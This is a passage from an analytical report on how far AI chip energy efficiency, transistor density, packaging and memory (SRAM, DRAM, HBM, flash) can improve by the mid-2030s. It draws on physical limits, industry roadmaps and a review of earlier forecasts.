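At 16 bits, Rubin is further from the limit than the chip it replaces, mostly because NVIDIA chose to improve 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic more. According to SemiAnalysis, Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor at those lower precisions but only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits, and its power rating has more than doubled from the B200's 1,000 watts. A chip may draw less than its rated power on 16-bit work, which would put Rubin closer to the limit. NVIDIA's figures for a whole 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these GPUs give similar factors, about 180 at 16 bits and 340 at 4 bits.

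So since 2022, chipmakers have narrowed the gap to the ceiling about 5-fold for 4-bit calculations, and very little for 16-bit ones. If the estimate of the ceiling is right, processors are still more than 100-fold below it on either measure.

### The case for a 10-fold limit

Michael Frank gave the lower estimate while he was a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. He and Edwards count the energy of a complete logic signal. A signal has to charge several channels in each transistor and more than one transistor in each gate, and the wiring and the gates it drives multiply the energy by another 30 to 40. On the industry roadmap, the energy of a typical signal stops falling at about 2 × 10^-16 joules around 2030, a reduction of only a factor of 2 from when they wrote. A further reduction by a factor of about 4 would bring the smallest parts of the circuit down to energies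 at which thermal noise causes errors. Together, the two reductions give a factor of about 8, which they round to 10.

Frank has a stake in the answer, because he has worked since the 1990s on the main alternative to ordinary CMOS. But the Ho model gives almost the same result with the roadmap's numbers. If the wire length is set to 190 nanometres and the voltage to 0.6 volts, with wire capacitance unchanged and everything else at its midpoint, the wires take 4.1 × 10^-15 joules per operation, about 80 times as much as the transistors. The ceiling drops to 1.5 × 10^13 16-bit operations per joule, 11 times the H100's figure and 9 times Rubin's.

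The two estimates therefore differ mainly in their assumptions about wires. To get a 200-fold improvement, engineers would have to shorten the wires, lower their capacitance and cut the voltage, all well beyond anything on the roadmap. This is physically possible, but nobody has a manufacturing process for it, and developing one takes many years. For the mid-2030s, 10-fold is probably the better estimate of what circuits alone can contribute.

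The A100 of 2020 did about 0.8 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. The median ceiling is about 380 times higher than that, and the ceiling with the roadmap's wires is about 19 times higher. Dettmers's 100-fold figure lies between the two.

Frank and Edwards's figure covers improvements to circuits but not to their arrangement, or architecture. They compare ASCI Red and Frontier, the world's fastest supercomputers in 1997 and 2022. Frontier does 41,570 times as many operations per joule, which they attribute to a gain of about 200-fold from devices multiplied by 208-fold from architecture. If architecture kept contributing equally, a 10-fold gain from circuits would mean a 100-fold gain overall. This looks unlikely for AI chips, because their largest architectural gains are nearly used up.

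Neither limit includes the energy needed to fetch data from outside the chip. Ho and colleagues estimate that accessing DRAM takes about 5 picojoules per bit, or 20 for a 4-bit number. Rubin uses about 0.07 picojoules per 4-bit operation, so it has to use each number it fetches about 300 times before the arithmetic takes as much energy as the fetch. A chip at the median ceiling would have to use each number more than 90,000 times. Dettmers's argument that memory is the real constraint gets stronger as processors approach the limit, unless memory improves along with them.

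### Beyond ordinary CMOS

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips could improve by about 2 orders of magnitude within today's technology and about 6 in all. Forethought is a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, and it presents the essay as a rough note. The first estimate comes from Ho and colleagues' 200-fold figure, so it doesn't independently support that figure.

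The second comes from the Landauer limit. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases 8 bits, and Forethought adds about 2 more for intermediate steps. The limit allows 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, so at 10 erasures per operation, a chip could perform up to 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13, so the gap is a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

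A reliable CMOS chip could not come close to the Landauer limit of kT ln 2, because it needs energy barriers of about 46 kT and dissipates that energy each time it switches. To reach the limit, a machine would have to recover nearly all the energy in its signals. Cooling the machine doesn't avoid the problem. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the physical minimum energy to flip at −269 °C. The Landauer limit is about 70 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from there to room temperature, which cancels the advantage. Real refrigerators need several times more.

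### Reversible computing

A computer can avoid the Landauer limit by not erasing anything. An AND gate erases information because two bits go in and one comes out. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10. A reversible circuit keeps enough bits to reconstruct its inputs. After computing an answer, it copies the answer out and runs its steps backwards, which returns every intermediate bit to its starting value without erasing any.

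The circuit also needs a power supply that can take energy back. An ordinary chip connects a wire abruptly to a fixed voltage, and charging and discharging it turns CV² into heat (C here is the capacitance of the whole wire). In adiabatic switching, the supply voltage rises gradually over a time t. The current is then a steady CV/t, and the heat it produces in a resistance R is

(CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × (RC/t)

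A longer ramp therefore wastes less energy. If t is 100 times RC, charging and discharging together waste only 2% of CV².

The drawback is that the chip runs slower. Doubling t halves both the energy per operation and the number of operations per second, so the chip's power falls to a quarter. Two such chips can do the work of one running at the original speed for half the power, as Hannah Earley of the London company Vaire explained to FirstPrinciples. Slowing down further eventually stops saving energy, because transistors leak constantly and a slower operation leaks for longer. The energy per operation is lowest when leakage makes up half of the power.

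In Frank and Edwards's preliminary simulations, this method did up to nearly 400 times as much computing per watt as conventional switching. The largest gains came when each die drew about a hundredth of a watt, whereas each of Rubin's two dies draws more than 1,000 watts. A datacentre would need an enormous amount of silicon to run at such low power per die.

Real chips have so far achieved much less. Vaire, which hired Frank in 2024, told Kahn (2025) that its first components could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but nobody outside the company had verified this at the time. In August 2025 it tested a chip called Ice River, which used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery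 factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. If these are ratios of the energy used without recovery to the energy used with it, they mean savings of 44% and 29%, which would explain both the company's claim and the measured 30%. The adder's figure is the relevant one because the capacitor array doesn't perform any computation.

Ice River is still an advance. Frank says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board resonator, the circuit that passes energy back and forth. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple. A second chip could therefore do considerably better. But the first used an old 22-nanometre process, and its 30% saving is only a 1.4-fold gain. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* still described Vaire as having a promising component but needing further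 demonstrators. Reversible chips could eventually matter a great deal, but they are unlikely to do much of the world's computing by the mid-2030s.

### How small can a transistor get?

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) bases its forecast on size instead of energy. In its model, two features explain 95% of the variation in speed among 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. One is the number of cores, and the other is the "process size", the length in nanometres that manufacturers use to name each generation of chips. The forecast extends both trends until each reaches a limit. Process size stops shrinking somewhere between about 3 nanometres and 0.7, which is slightly more than the width of a silicon atom. After that, designers can still fit in more cores by giving each one fewer transistors, until the cores become too simple to work well.

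The median dates for the two limits are 2030 and 2033. In the model, the speed of the best GPUs, excluding tensor cores, levels off between 2027 and 2035 at 10^14 to 10^15 FP32 operations per second. The model also leaves out three-dimensional designs and does not account for heat explicitly.

Rubin does 1.3 × 10^14 FP32 operations per second, which is already within the predicted range. It uses two large dies that each do 65 trillion, while the H100 did 67 trillion with one in 2022, so FP32 speed per die has not improved in four years. This is weak evidence of a physical limit, because NVIDIA has been giving the space to tensor cores. With them, Rubin does 4 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, four times the top of the forecast range. The forecast may therefore turn out to be right about FP32 but of little use for predicting AI hardware.

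The forecast's treatment of size has held up less well. In June 2026 IBM (2026) announced chip technology at what it calls the 0.7-nanometre node, which is the forecast's hard boundary. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that it could reach the market within five years, close to Epoch AI's median date. But transistors have not shrunk to the size of atoms. The name of a node no longer measures anything physical (The Next Web, *IBM says it has built the first sub-1nm chip technology*, 2026). If it did, moving from 2 nanometres to 0.7 would fit 8 times as many transistors in the same area. SiliconANGLE's *IBM says new sub-one-nanometer architecture paves the way for the next decade* (2026) gives the increase over IBM's 2-nanometre chip as nearly twofold. IBM achieved this by stacking transistors, which the forecast excluded.

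The transistors in IBM's 2-nanometre process have gates 12 nanometres long, more than twenty times the 0.5-nanometre repeat of the silicon crystal. Each transistor in the H100 takes up about 10,000 square nanometres. Ho and colleagues' cautious estimate for the smallest possible transistor is 15 nanometres across, or 225 square nanometres, so about 45 would fit in the area of one H100 transistor. Heat and manufacturing will probably stop progress well before the size of atoms, the first barrier on Dettmers's list, does.

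### What an energy limit means for pace and price

These limits don't determine how quickly chips will reach them. At constant precision, the computation chips do per joule has recently grown about 13-fold in a decade. If that continued, a 170-fold gain from Rubin would take 20 years, so chips would not reach the physical limit until the mid-2040s. With the wires in the roadmap, only a 9-fold gain remains, which would take less than nine years at the same rate.

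The energy limits are also a poor guide to prices in the near term. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. A 200-fold gain in efficiency alone would have cut the owner's total cost by only 9%. Slowing chips down to save energy would not have been worthwhile, since running two H100s at half the power of one would have saved $1,500 of electricity but required a second $30,000 chip. If chips became free but no more efficient, computing would become only 11 times cheaper, because the electricity bill would remain. The price of computing can therefore fall about 10-fold without any progress in energy efficiency, but a 100-fold fall without such progress would require cheaper electricity too.

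A company that cannot get more electricity is in a different position. If its 100-megawatt site is already using all its power, it can do more computing only by using less energy per operation, and it may be willing to buy twice as many chips to halve that energy.

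## What do industry roadmaps promise for processors by the mid-2030s?

The chip industry plans to fit about 2.4 times as many transistors into a given area by the mid-2030s, and to cut the energy needed to switch each one to between a quarter and two thirds of today's level. Chipmakers also plan much larger packages containing many pieces of silicon, which make a processor faster but barely improve its speed per dollar or per joule.

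### Shorter cells

imec, a Belgian research centre that develops manufacturing processes with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and NVIDIA, has published a schedule that runs to 2038. It names generations in ångströms, so A14 stands for 1.4 nanometres, but two other lengths determine how much logic fits on a chip. The gate pitch is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and the cell height is the height of the standard blocks from which designers assemble circuits. The table takes both from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. The last column compares their product with that of N2, the current 2-nanometre generation.

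| Node | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Logic density, N2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 | 132 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

A 2.4-fold gain in ten years is growth of about 9% a year. Doubling every two years would give 32-fold.

Most of the gain comes from shorter cells, because the gate pitch hardly shrinks. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which engineers from chip companies and universities write for the professional body IEEE, explains why in its transistor chapter, *More Moore* (2020). A gate much shorter than 12 nanometres loses control of the current, and the metal contact beside it needs about 14 nanometres to keep its resistance acceptable. With some 6 nanometres of insulation on either side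 of the gate, the pitch can't go below about 38 nanometres.

Designers can still save height by changing the transistor. Until recently, the channel of an advanced transistor was an upright fin with the gate on three sides. In the 2-nanometre generation, manufacturers have moved to nanosheets, thin horizontal layers of silicon with the gate wrapped around them. This gives the gate better control of the current, so the transistor can run at a lower voltage and use less energy per operation. IRDS does not project that the voltage will keep falling afterwards.

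The next shape, the CFET, stacks the two opposite types of transistor in a CMOS circuit, which now sit side by side. Stacking saves area but probably not much energy, because the long, narrow contacts to the lower transistor add resistance and capacitance. Lammers reports that TSMC's researchers have built a working CFET inverter, the simplest logic circuit, at a gate pitch of 48 nanometres. Nobody sells a CFET product yet. IRDS expected stacked pairs in 2028 and the industry website SemiWiki around 2029, while imec now expects them in 2033.

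Backside power delivery moves a chip's power lines below the transistors. They have run above the transistors, in the same layers as the signal wiring, where the two compete for space. TSMC's first process with this change, A16, is otherwise essentially its N2P process, so comparing the two shows the effect of the move. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that A16 uses 15% to 20% less power at the same speed and is 7% to 10% denser, but costs more. TSMC had scheduled A16 for 2026 but now expects volume production in 2027. It says that the process will be ready on time and that the production date depends on customers.

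### How much energy each generation saves

TSMC makes NVIDIA's chips, so its plans matter most for AI. For each new manufacturing process, it promises either more speed at the same power or less power at the same speed, and a customer can't get both gains in full. Only the power figure directly shows how much less energy an operation takes. TSMC plans to start production on its A14 process in 2028 and promises that it will use up to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed.

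AI chips will probably follow a different path, from N2P to A16 and then to A12, which also has backside power and is due in 2029. TSMC has given no figures for A12, but Tom's Hardware expects it to use about 25% to 30% less power than A16, similar to A14's improvement over N2. Since A16 uses 15% to 20% less power than N2P, A12 would need 56% to 64% as much energy per operation as N2P. Efficiency would therefore improve 1.6- to 1.8-fold in roughly four years, or 3- to 4-fold in ten years at the same pace.

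The IRDS roadmap forecast about the same total saving, but over fourteen years. It projected that the energy per switching operation would fall by an average of 11% per generation across six generations from 2020 to 2034. The five steps between them would reduce the energy to 56% of its 2020 level, a 1.8-fold efficiency gain over the whole period, or 1.5-fold in ten years. The roadmap's target was a reduction of more than 30% per generation, which would have compounded to a 6-fold gain by 2034. The forecast is lower than the target because voltage and capacitance have almost stopped falling. TSMC's figures are higher, probably because manufacturers choose favourable test circuits and because the IRDS edition is six years old.

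The estimate that processors might do 12 times as much computation per joule in ten years is based on an assumed 2.5-fold gain from smaller transistors. Using the IRDS forecast for that gain lowers the total to about 7-fold, while using TSMC's pace raises it to between 14-fold and 20-fold.

Heat also keeps performance from rising as fast as density. IRDS expected the area of a circuit to shrink by 28% per generation, so five generations would fit 5.2 times as many transistors into the same area. If each used 1.8 times less energy per switching and ran at the old clock speed, the chip would give off nearly three times as much heat per square millimetre. IRDS calculated that to keep the heat constant, the average clock would have to fall from 3.1 billion ticks a second in 2020 to 0.8 billion in 2034. Five times as many transistors at a quarter of the speed would do only about 1.3 times as much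 work. Better cooling would help, and a chip can use spare transistors for memory, which switches less often.

### Bigger packages

A manufacturer can print only about 800 square millimetres of chip at once, an area known as the reticle limit. To build larger processors, TSMC mounts several dies on an interposer, a base layer that contains the wiring between them. TSMC is producing packages of 5.5 reticles and plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about 10 large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory (TSMC, 2026). For 2029 it plans a 40-reticle system that takes up much of a silicon wafer. The 14- and 40-reticle versions are production targets, and no customer has yet shipped a product using either.

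Going from 5.5 reticles to 40 increases the silicon area about sevenfold. If energy efficiency also rose 12-fold and power grew in proportion to area, the processor would be almost 90 times as fast as a present-day one. Speed per device could therefore get close to the top of the 10-to-100 range. But the owner would pay for seven times as much silicon and electricity. Even ten dies, each drawing as much power as one of Rubin's, would need more than 11 kilowatts.

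Joining dies this way does save some energy by shortening the links between them, and stacking finished dies shortens them further. AMD's MI300A already stacks nine compute dies on four others that handle on-chip memory and communication, according to Liu and Wong in *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU*. TSMC expects to stack one A14 die on another in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per area as in the 2-nanometre version.

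Stacking could matter a lot for energy use in the long run, since estimates of the physical limit differ mainly over how short the wires can get. But two layers of busy arithmetic units produce twice the heat of one in the same area, and the heat from one layer has to pass through the other. imec expects hot spots to become a bigger problem. IRDS warned that building circuits in several tiers raises the cost of each wafer and adds manufacturing steps, and suggested simpler tiers with one function each, such as memory in one and communication in another. Such single-function tiers are more likely than tall stacks of processors by the mid-2030s.

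### The optimists' forecast

In a 2024 article, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, and Philip Wong, then its chief scientist, predicted a GPU with more than a trillion transistors within a decade, compared with about 100 billion in a typical AI chip at the time. Intel aimed to fit a trillion transistors in one package by 2030, I-Connect007 reports.

This forecast of a trillion transistors in one package will probably come true early, but it is less impressive than it sounds because it requires no improvement in the transistors themselves. TSMC's 14-reticle package would hold ten large dies in 2028, and at 100 billion transistors each, they would total a trillion.

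Liu and Wong say that "energy-efficient performance" has tripled every two years for 15 years and will continue to do so, which would be a 243-fold gain in a decade. The measure multiplies energy efficiency by speed, so if both grew equally, each would improve about 16-fold. That is close to the upper estimate from TSMC's own nodes, so Liu and Wong's forecast for energy efficiency alone is fairly ordinary.

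Liu and Wong expect the trend to last because engineers can still improve materials, circuits, packaging and the division of work between dies, and the density of vertical connections between stacked dies could grow another 10-fold or more. They also concede that the easy period is over. For fifty years everyone in the industry knew that the next step was to shrink the transistor, but now they have to choose among many harder steps.

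### A government target of 100-fold

The US Department of Energy has set a much higher target. Its office for advanced materials and manufacturing wants microelectronics to become 100 times as energy-efficient in ten years and 1,000 times in twenty, according to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026).

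Mamaluy and colleagues, most of whom work at Sandia National Laboratories, argue that better digital transistors alone can't reach the target. They calculate that a state-of-the-art nanosheet transistor uses 30 to 50 attojoules (10^-18 joules) each time it switches. One multiplication and addition takes thousands of these switching events, so even an efficient 8-bit design needs about 0.1 picojoules for its logic. Fetching data can use hundreds of times more energy, and cooling and power conversion add another 10% to 50%.

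Mamaluy and colleagues propose analogue computing as an alternative. An analogue circuit can represent a number by an amount of charge and multiply with a handful of charge transfers, instead of the thousands of switchings a digital circuit needs. One proposed cell needs only two transistors and a capacitor. But the transistors would have to respond in proportion to their input and hold their charge without leaking, and chipmakers have spent six decades optimising them to be either on or off. To find suitable designs, Mamaluy and colleagues propose using simulations, their own line of research. They have not demonstrated an accelerator, so there is little reason to expect a product by the mid-2030s.

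The target is also ambiguous. Mamaluy and colleagues put today's systems at 10 to 100 picojoules per operation and the goal at 0.001 to 0.1. Rubin's 0.07 picojoules per 4-bit operation already meets that goal. Rubin's figure leaves out much of the energy for moving data, but it shows how much the result depends on which operations and which energy use are counted. Counting 16-bit operations at peak speed would give a starting point of 0.6 picojoules. A 100-fold gain from there would bring chips within a factor of 2 of the efficiency ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated for ordinary CMOS. Chipmakers are very unlikely to get that close in ten years.

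### Do transistors still get cheaper?

Jensen Huang had declared Moore's law finished by 2021, and he has not changed his mind. He heads a company that sells chip designs, so he benefits if customers believe that progress comes from design and not from cheaper transistors. But the sceptics have a good economic argument. The magazine Asterisk reported in 2023 that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometre generation, and has since risen. The densest chips kept improving, but their transistors cost buyers more.

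A new process can be better in every technical respect and still make each transistor more expensive. IRDS aimed to keep the rise in wafer cost below 30% per generation. A14 fits 1.23 times as much logic into an area as N2 does, so if an A14 wafer cost 30% more than an N2 wafer, each transistor would cost about 6% more. Older generations avoided this because each one roughly doubled the density.

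Cost also affects which printing machines chipmakers use. A new type, High-NA EUV, can print 8-nanometre features in a single exposure, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, and Intel has had one since December 2023. TSMC plans to do without them through 2029 because they are very expensive and its engineers keep finding ways to get more from the old machines.

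The roadmaps give little reason to expect cheaper computing from cheaper transistors. Lower prices would have to come from designs that do more with each transistor, from factories that have paid off their equipment, or from smaller profit margins. NVIDIA has room to cut its margins, but no roadmap covers profit margins.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

IRDS has repeatedly postponed the date when it expects the spacing of chip features to stop shrinking. *More Moore* (2016) put it around 2024, and the 2020 edition moved it to 2028. The 2020s editions then delayed reaching a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nanometres from 2028 to 2033.

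These delays could be good news, because the predicted end keeps moving further away, or bad news, because progress keeps arriving late. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, which reports the move to 2033, leaves the question open. The gate pitch supports the second reading. The 2020 edition had it levelling off at 38 nanometres, later editions still end at 38, and imec expects 39 only in 2038. The expected minimum has barely changed, but the date for reaching it has slipped by about a decade. Manufacturers have partly made up for this in other ways, such as backside power, so IRDS (2023) expects the area per device to shrink faster than the features themselves.

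*Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, a 2021 post, argued that AI hardware had far more room to improve than the industry's gloom implied, and described the growth of transistor density as surprisingly robust. In the retrospective, the same author grades the post and sees "a stark lack of progress" in density. The density of the best chips has risen only about 35% since Apple's M1 chip of 2020. That is 6% or 7% a year, so imec's 9% would be a slight acceleration.

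Other claims in the post did better. As the author predicted, AI companies have bought far more computing power than anyone was used to, and connections between chips have met or exceeded the targets quoted in the post. The claim that AI performance would rise with transistor density could not be tested, because specialised arithmetic units raised performance so much that they hid the effect of density. The author thinks it is too early to judge whether 3D stacking can add orders of magnitude, and admits to having underrated how often the most boring solution wins. New nanotechnologies have very rarely reached production, which is a good reason to expect less from analogue cells and other radical designs within ten years.

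Sceptics have also been too optimistic about density. The same Asterisk article that said transistors were no longer getting cheaper forecast that 3D designs and packaging would raise density at least 10-fold by 2030. imec schedules a 1.5-fold increase by then.

In the comments on the 2021 post, Jacob Cannell gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would do about 10 times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of about 100 times. In the retrospective, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, graded this forecast. It estimated that chips so far do about 2.9 times as many operations per joule in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and extrapolated this to about 8 times by 2028.

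When Cannell wrote, NVIDIA's best chip was the A100. By manufacturers' ratings, the B200 does about 3 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the A100, and Rubin does about twice as many as the A100. Claude's figure for the gain so far was therefore about right, but the extrapolation looks too high. The gain was 2.9-fold in four years, and the same rate would bring it to only about 6-fold by the end of 2028. Rubin is also less efficient than the B200 at 16 bits, so its successor would have to be nearly five times as efficient as Rubin to reach 10-fold.

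Cannell's forecast has almost come true already if operations on fewer bits are counted. The A100 does about 1.6 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, and Rubin does 15 trillion 4-bit operations, more than 9 times as many. This is probably the fairer comparison, since Cannell expected only about a 2-fold gain from manufacturing and about a 5-fold gain from better units for low-precision arithmetic. A 100-fold gain by 2028 looks unachievable by either measure.

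## How much can memory and storage still grow?

By the mid-2030s, most memory and storage devices will probably hold two to five times as much data as they do now. Bandwidth has more room to grow, because engineers can add wires between memory and processor even after the memory cells stop shrinking. Prices are harder to forecast, since a shortage in 2026 made DRAM several times more expensive within a year.

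### SRAM has almost stopped shrinking

An SRAM cell stores a bit in a loop of two inverters that keep each other in their current state. Two more transistors connect the loop to the rest of the chip. The loop is reliable only if its transistors closely match, and random differences between transistors grow as the transistors shrink. If the transistors match poorly, the bit can flip when the processor reads it.

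TSMC's densest SRAM cell shrank from about 0.07 square micrometres in its 16-nanometre process of 2015 to 0.021 in its N5 process of 2020, but its size has hardly changed since. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reports 0.021 for N3E, a later 3-nanometre process. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gave 0.0175 for the 2-nanometre generation, but LaPedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* reports that the design TSMC later presented still had a cell of 0.021.

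The 2-nanometre process fits about 10% more SRAM into the same area, 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, because TSMC's designers shrank the circuits around the cells. Intel reached the same density, which Design & Reuse (2025) describes as a gain of up to 23% for Intel. Shrinking the surrounding circuits further could add only 25% more at most, because cells of 0.021 square micrometres with nothing around them would reach 47.6 megabits per square millimetre.

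At TSMC's density, an 800-square-millimetre die covered entirely in SRAM would hold 3.8 gigabytes. Dettmers wrote in 2020 that larger SRAM is slower because signals have to cross longer wires, and cells that don't shrink make this worse. Chipmakers can add capacity by stacking dies, and stacked transistors may eventually reduce the cell's footprint. Even so, doubling the density by the mid-2030s would be a good result.

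### Why the DRAM capacitor resists shrinking

DRAM stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, with one transistor to let the charge in and out. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) describes a capacitor about 1,000 nanometres tall and a few tens of nanometres wide, which holds about 40,000 electrons when full. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell as often as every 32 milliseconds.

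To read a cell, the chip connects its capacitor to a shared wire called a bitline, whose own capacitance is about five times as large. The charge spreads over both, and the voltage drops to roughly a fifth. An amplifier at the end of the bitline then has to tell a 1 from a 0. If the capacitor stored much less charge, the amplifier would make mistakes. Amplifiers also get less sensitive as they shrink.

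A smaller cell therefore needs a capacitor that is narrower but stores almost as much charge. Capacitance depends on the area of the capacitor's walls, which is proportional to width times height. Doubling the number of cells per unit area makes each capacitor 0.7 times as wide, so it has to be 1.4 times as tall, which doubles its ratio of height to width. That ratio is already near 100 to 1, and manufacturers have to etch a straight hole of this shape for every bit and coat its walls with flawless layers a few nanometres thick.

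DRAM density used to grow about 100-fold a decade but has recently grown about 2-fold, according to Patel and his co-authors. ALLPCB, an electronics site, gives a much faster trend: prototypes shown at a leading chip conference became ten times as dense every 11 years from 1999 to 2023. But that trend measures prototypes rather than products, and the 24-year average includes the faster early years. The market fits the lower figure better, since 16-gigabit chips went into volume production around 2016 and were still the most common kind in 2024.

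The next improvement is a more compact cell. Engineers measure cells in F, the width of the narrowest line a process can print, now just over 10 nanometres. Today's cells cover 6F². Standing the transistor upright under the capacitor reduces this to 4F², which fits 50% more cells into the same area (The Korea Times, *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance*, 2026). Cells in a single layer can't be smaller than this, because each sits where two lines cross and each line needs a space beside it, which makes the cell at least 2F by 2F.

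Manufacturers disagree about whether 4F² DRAM is worth making. The Chinese company CXMT said it would launch a 4F² product by the end of 2026, but didn't give its capacity or speed. Samsung was reported to be planning one for 2028, but Tom's Hardware's *CXMT president says company’s first 4F² DRAM will be a server DDR5* (2026) says that date is no longer firm. Micron has dropped the idea because it sees no way to keep shrinking the cells. Its next process, due in the second half of 2027, will raise density by about 25% with the old layout, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron details ambitious DRAM and NAND roadmap*. Three or four steps of that size by 2036 would make DRAM about twice as dense, or slightly more.

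### What 3D DRAM would change

Micron's technology chief, Scott DeBoer, says DRAM is "nearing atomic limits" and that the company is working on two generations of 3D DRAM. In 3D DRAM, manufacturers build many layers of cells on one wafer, with the capacitors lying on their sides, whereas HBM stacks finished chips. The density of 3D DRAM depends mainly on the number of layers and much less on the feature size, F.

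Samsung has shown a design with 16 layers, according to the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網's *DRAM微縮走到極限，三星、SK海力士、鎧俠掀3D記憶體堆疊大戰* (2026). Sixteen layers wouldn't give 16 times the density, because capacitors laid flat take up more area. If F is 11 nanometres, a 6F² cell covers about 730 square nanometres, while one of today's capacitors laid flat would cover about 27,000. A chip using those capacitors would need nearly 40 layers to match the density of a single layer of 6F² cells. Designers can use shorter, thicker capacitors, but the 16-layer design probably does more to demonstrate the method than to improve density.

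Tom's Hardware's *Samsung puts 3D DRAM on the roadmap, stacked DRAM to follow* reports that Samsung plans stacked DRAM for the early 2030s. Micron has given no date. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* is more optimistic about 3D DRAM than its author was in 2021. There has been little news about most rival kinds of memory. If 3D DRAM arrives on time, chips might hold four times as much by 2036. Without it, doubling is more likely.

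### HBM gets its bandwidth from wires

An ordinary low-power DRAM chip exchanges data over 16 wires. The early HBM generations used 1,024 per stack, and HBM4 uses 2,048. Each wire can carry 8 gigabits per second, so an HBM4 stack delivers 2,048 × 8 ÷ 8, or about 2,000 gigabytes per second.

The table combines published standards with a long-range roadmap from the Korean university KAIST. The HBM2 figures come from TechPowerUp, the HBM4 figures from James (2025), and most of those for later generations from Blocks and Files' *Four more HBM generations to arrive*.

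| Generation | Year | Gigabytes per stack | Terabytes per second per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 8 | 0.26 |
| HBM2, revised | 2018 | 24 | 0.31 |
| HBM3E | 2024 | 36 to 48 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| HBM4 | 2025 | 64 | 2 |
| HBM5 | 2029 (KAIST) | 80 | 4 |
| HBM6 | 2032 (KAIST) | 96 to 120 | 8 |
| HBM7 | 2035 (KAIST) | 160 to 192 | 24 |

Capacity and bandwidth both grew about 8-fold from HBM2 to HBM4. Researchers at KAIST expect bandwidth to grow another 12-fold by 2035, but capacity only 3-fold. A processor could then read its entire memory about 125 times a second, up from about 31 with HBM4. This would speed up language models that are limited by memory bandwidth.

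Tom's Hardware's *HBM development roadmap revealed* calls the roadmap hypothetical, and its last step, from HBM6 to HBM7, triples bandwidth in three years. The starting point has also risen. SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung's HBM4 runs at up to 13 gigabits per second on each wire, which gives a stack 3.3 terabytes per second. HBM7 would have only 7 times that bandwidth.

A processor can also use more memory stacks. KAIST's example for 2035 has 32 and draws about 15 kilowatts, according to heise online's *15,000 watts*. Its total bandwidth would be about 770 terabytes per second, 35 times the 22 terabytes per second that NVIDIA gives for Rubin. But it would use nearly seven times as much power, so bandwidth per watt would rise only about 5-fold, close to the 6-fold rise per decade in Del Sozzo and colleagues' GPU data.

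Patel and colleagues estimate that moving a bit out of a DRAM chip takes 2 picojoules, 20 times as much energy as moving it in or out of the cell. A bank, the basic block of a DRAM chip, opens a row of about 8,000 bits at once but passes on only 256 at a time. Better wiring could therefore raise bandwidth a lot without changing the cells.

Samsung wants to do this by putting the memory on top of the processor. Its targets for this product, zHBM, are eight times the performance of HBM4E, which customers are now testing, and three times the performance per watt (The Korea Times, *Samsung showcases chip 3D architecture strategy at SEMICON Taiwan*, 2026). Micron is developing something similar. Heat is the obvious problem, because DRAM leaks charge faster when it is hot, and the processor below may give off more than a kilowatt. Samsung has not announced a launch date.

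HBM also cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM in 2024, partly because the vertical connections take up so much room that an HBM die is twice the size of a standard die with the same capacity. Taller stacks raise capacity but don't make each die cheaper.

### Flash grows upwards

A flash cell is a transistor with an insulated layer that traps electrons. The trapped charge stays there for years without power and changes the voltage at which the transistor turns on. A cell can store more than one bit if it can hold several distinguishable levels of charge, but n bits require 2^n levels. Going from three bits to four adds 33% to capacity but doubles the levels from 8 to 16. A fifth bit would add 25% and require 32 levels. Narrower gaps between levels make the cell slower to read and write and quicker to wear out.

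Most of the recent growth in flash storage has come from stacking memory cells in layers. By the mid-2010s, cells arranged in a single layer had become so small that they held too few electrons to store data reliably, so manufacturers started stacking them. They deposit hundreds of thin films, etch holes through the whole stack and line each hole with the materials of a cell, which forms a cell at every layer. Chips have gone from 48 layers in about 2016 to between 300 and 400, a 6- to 8-fold increase.

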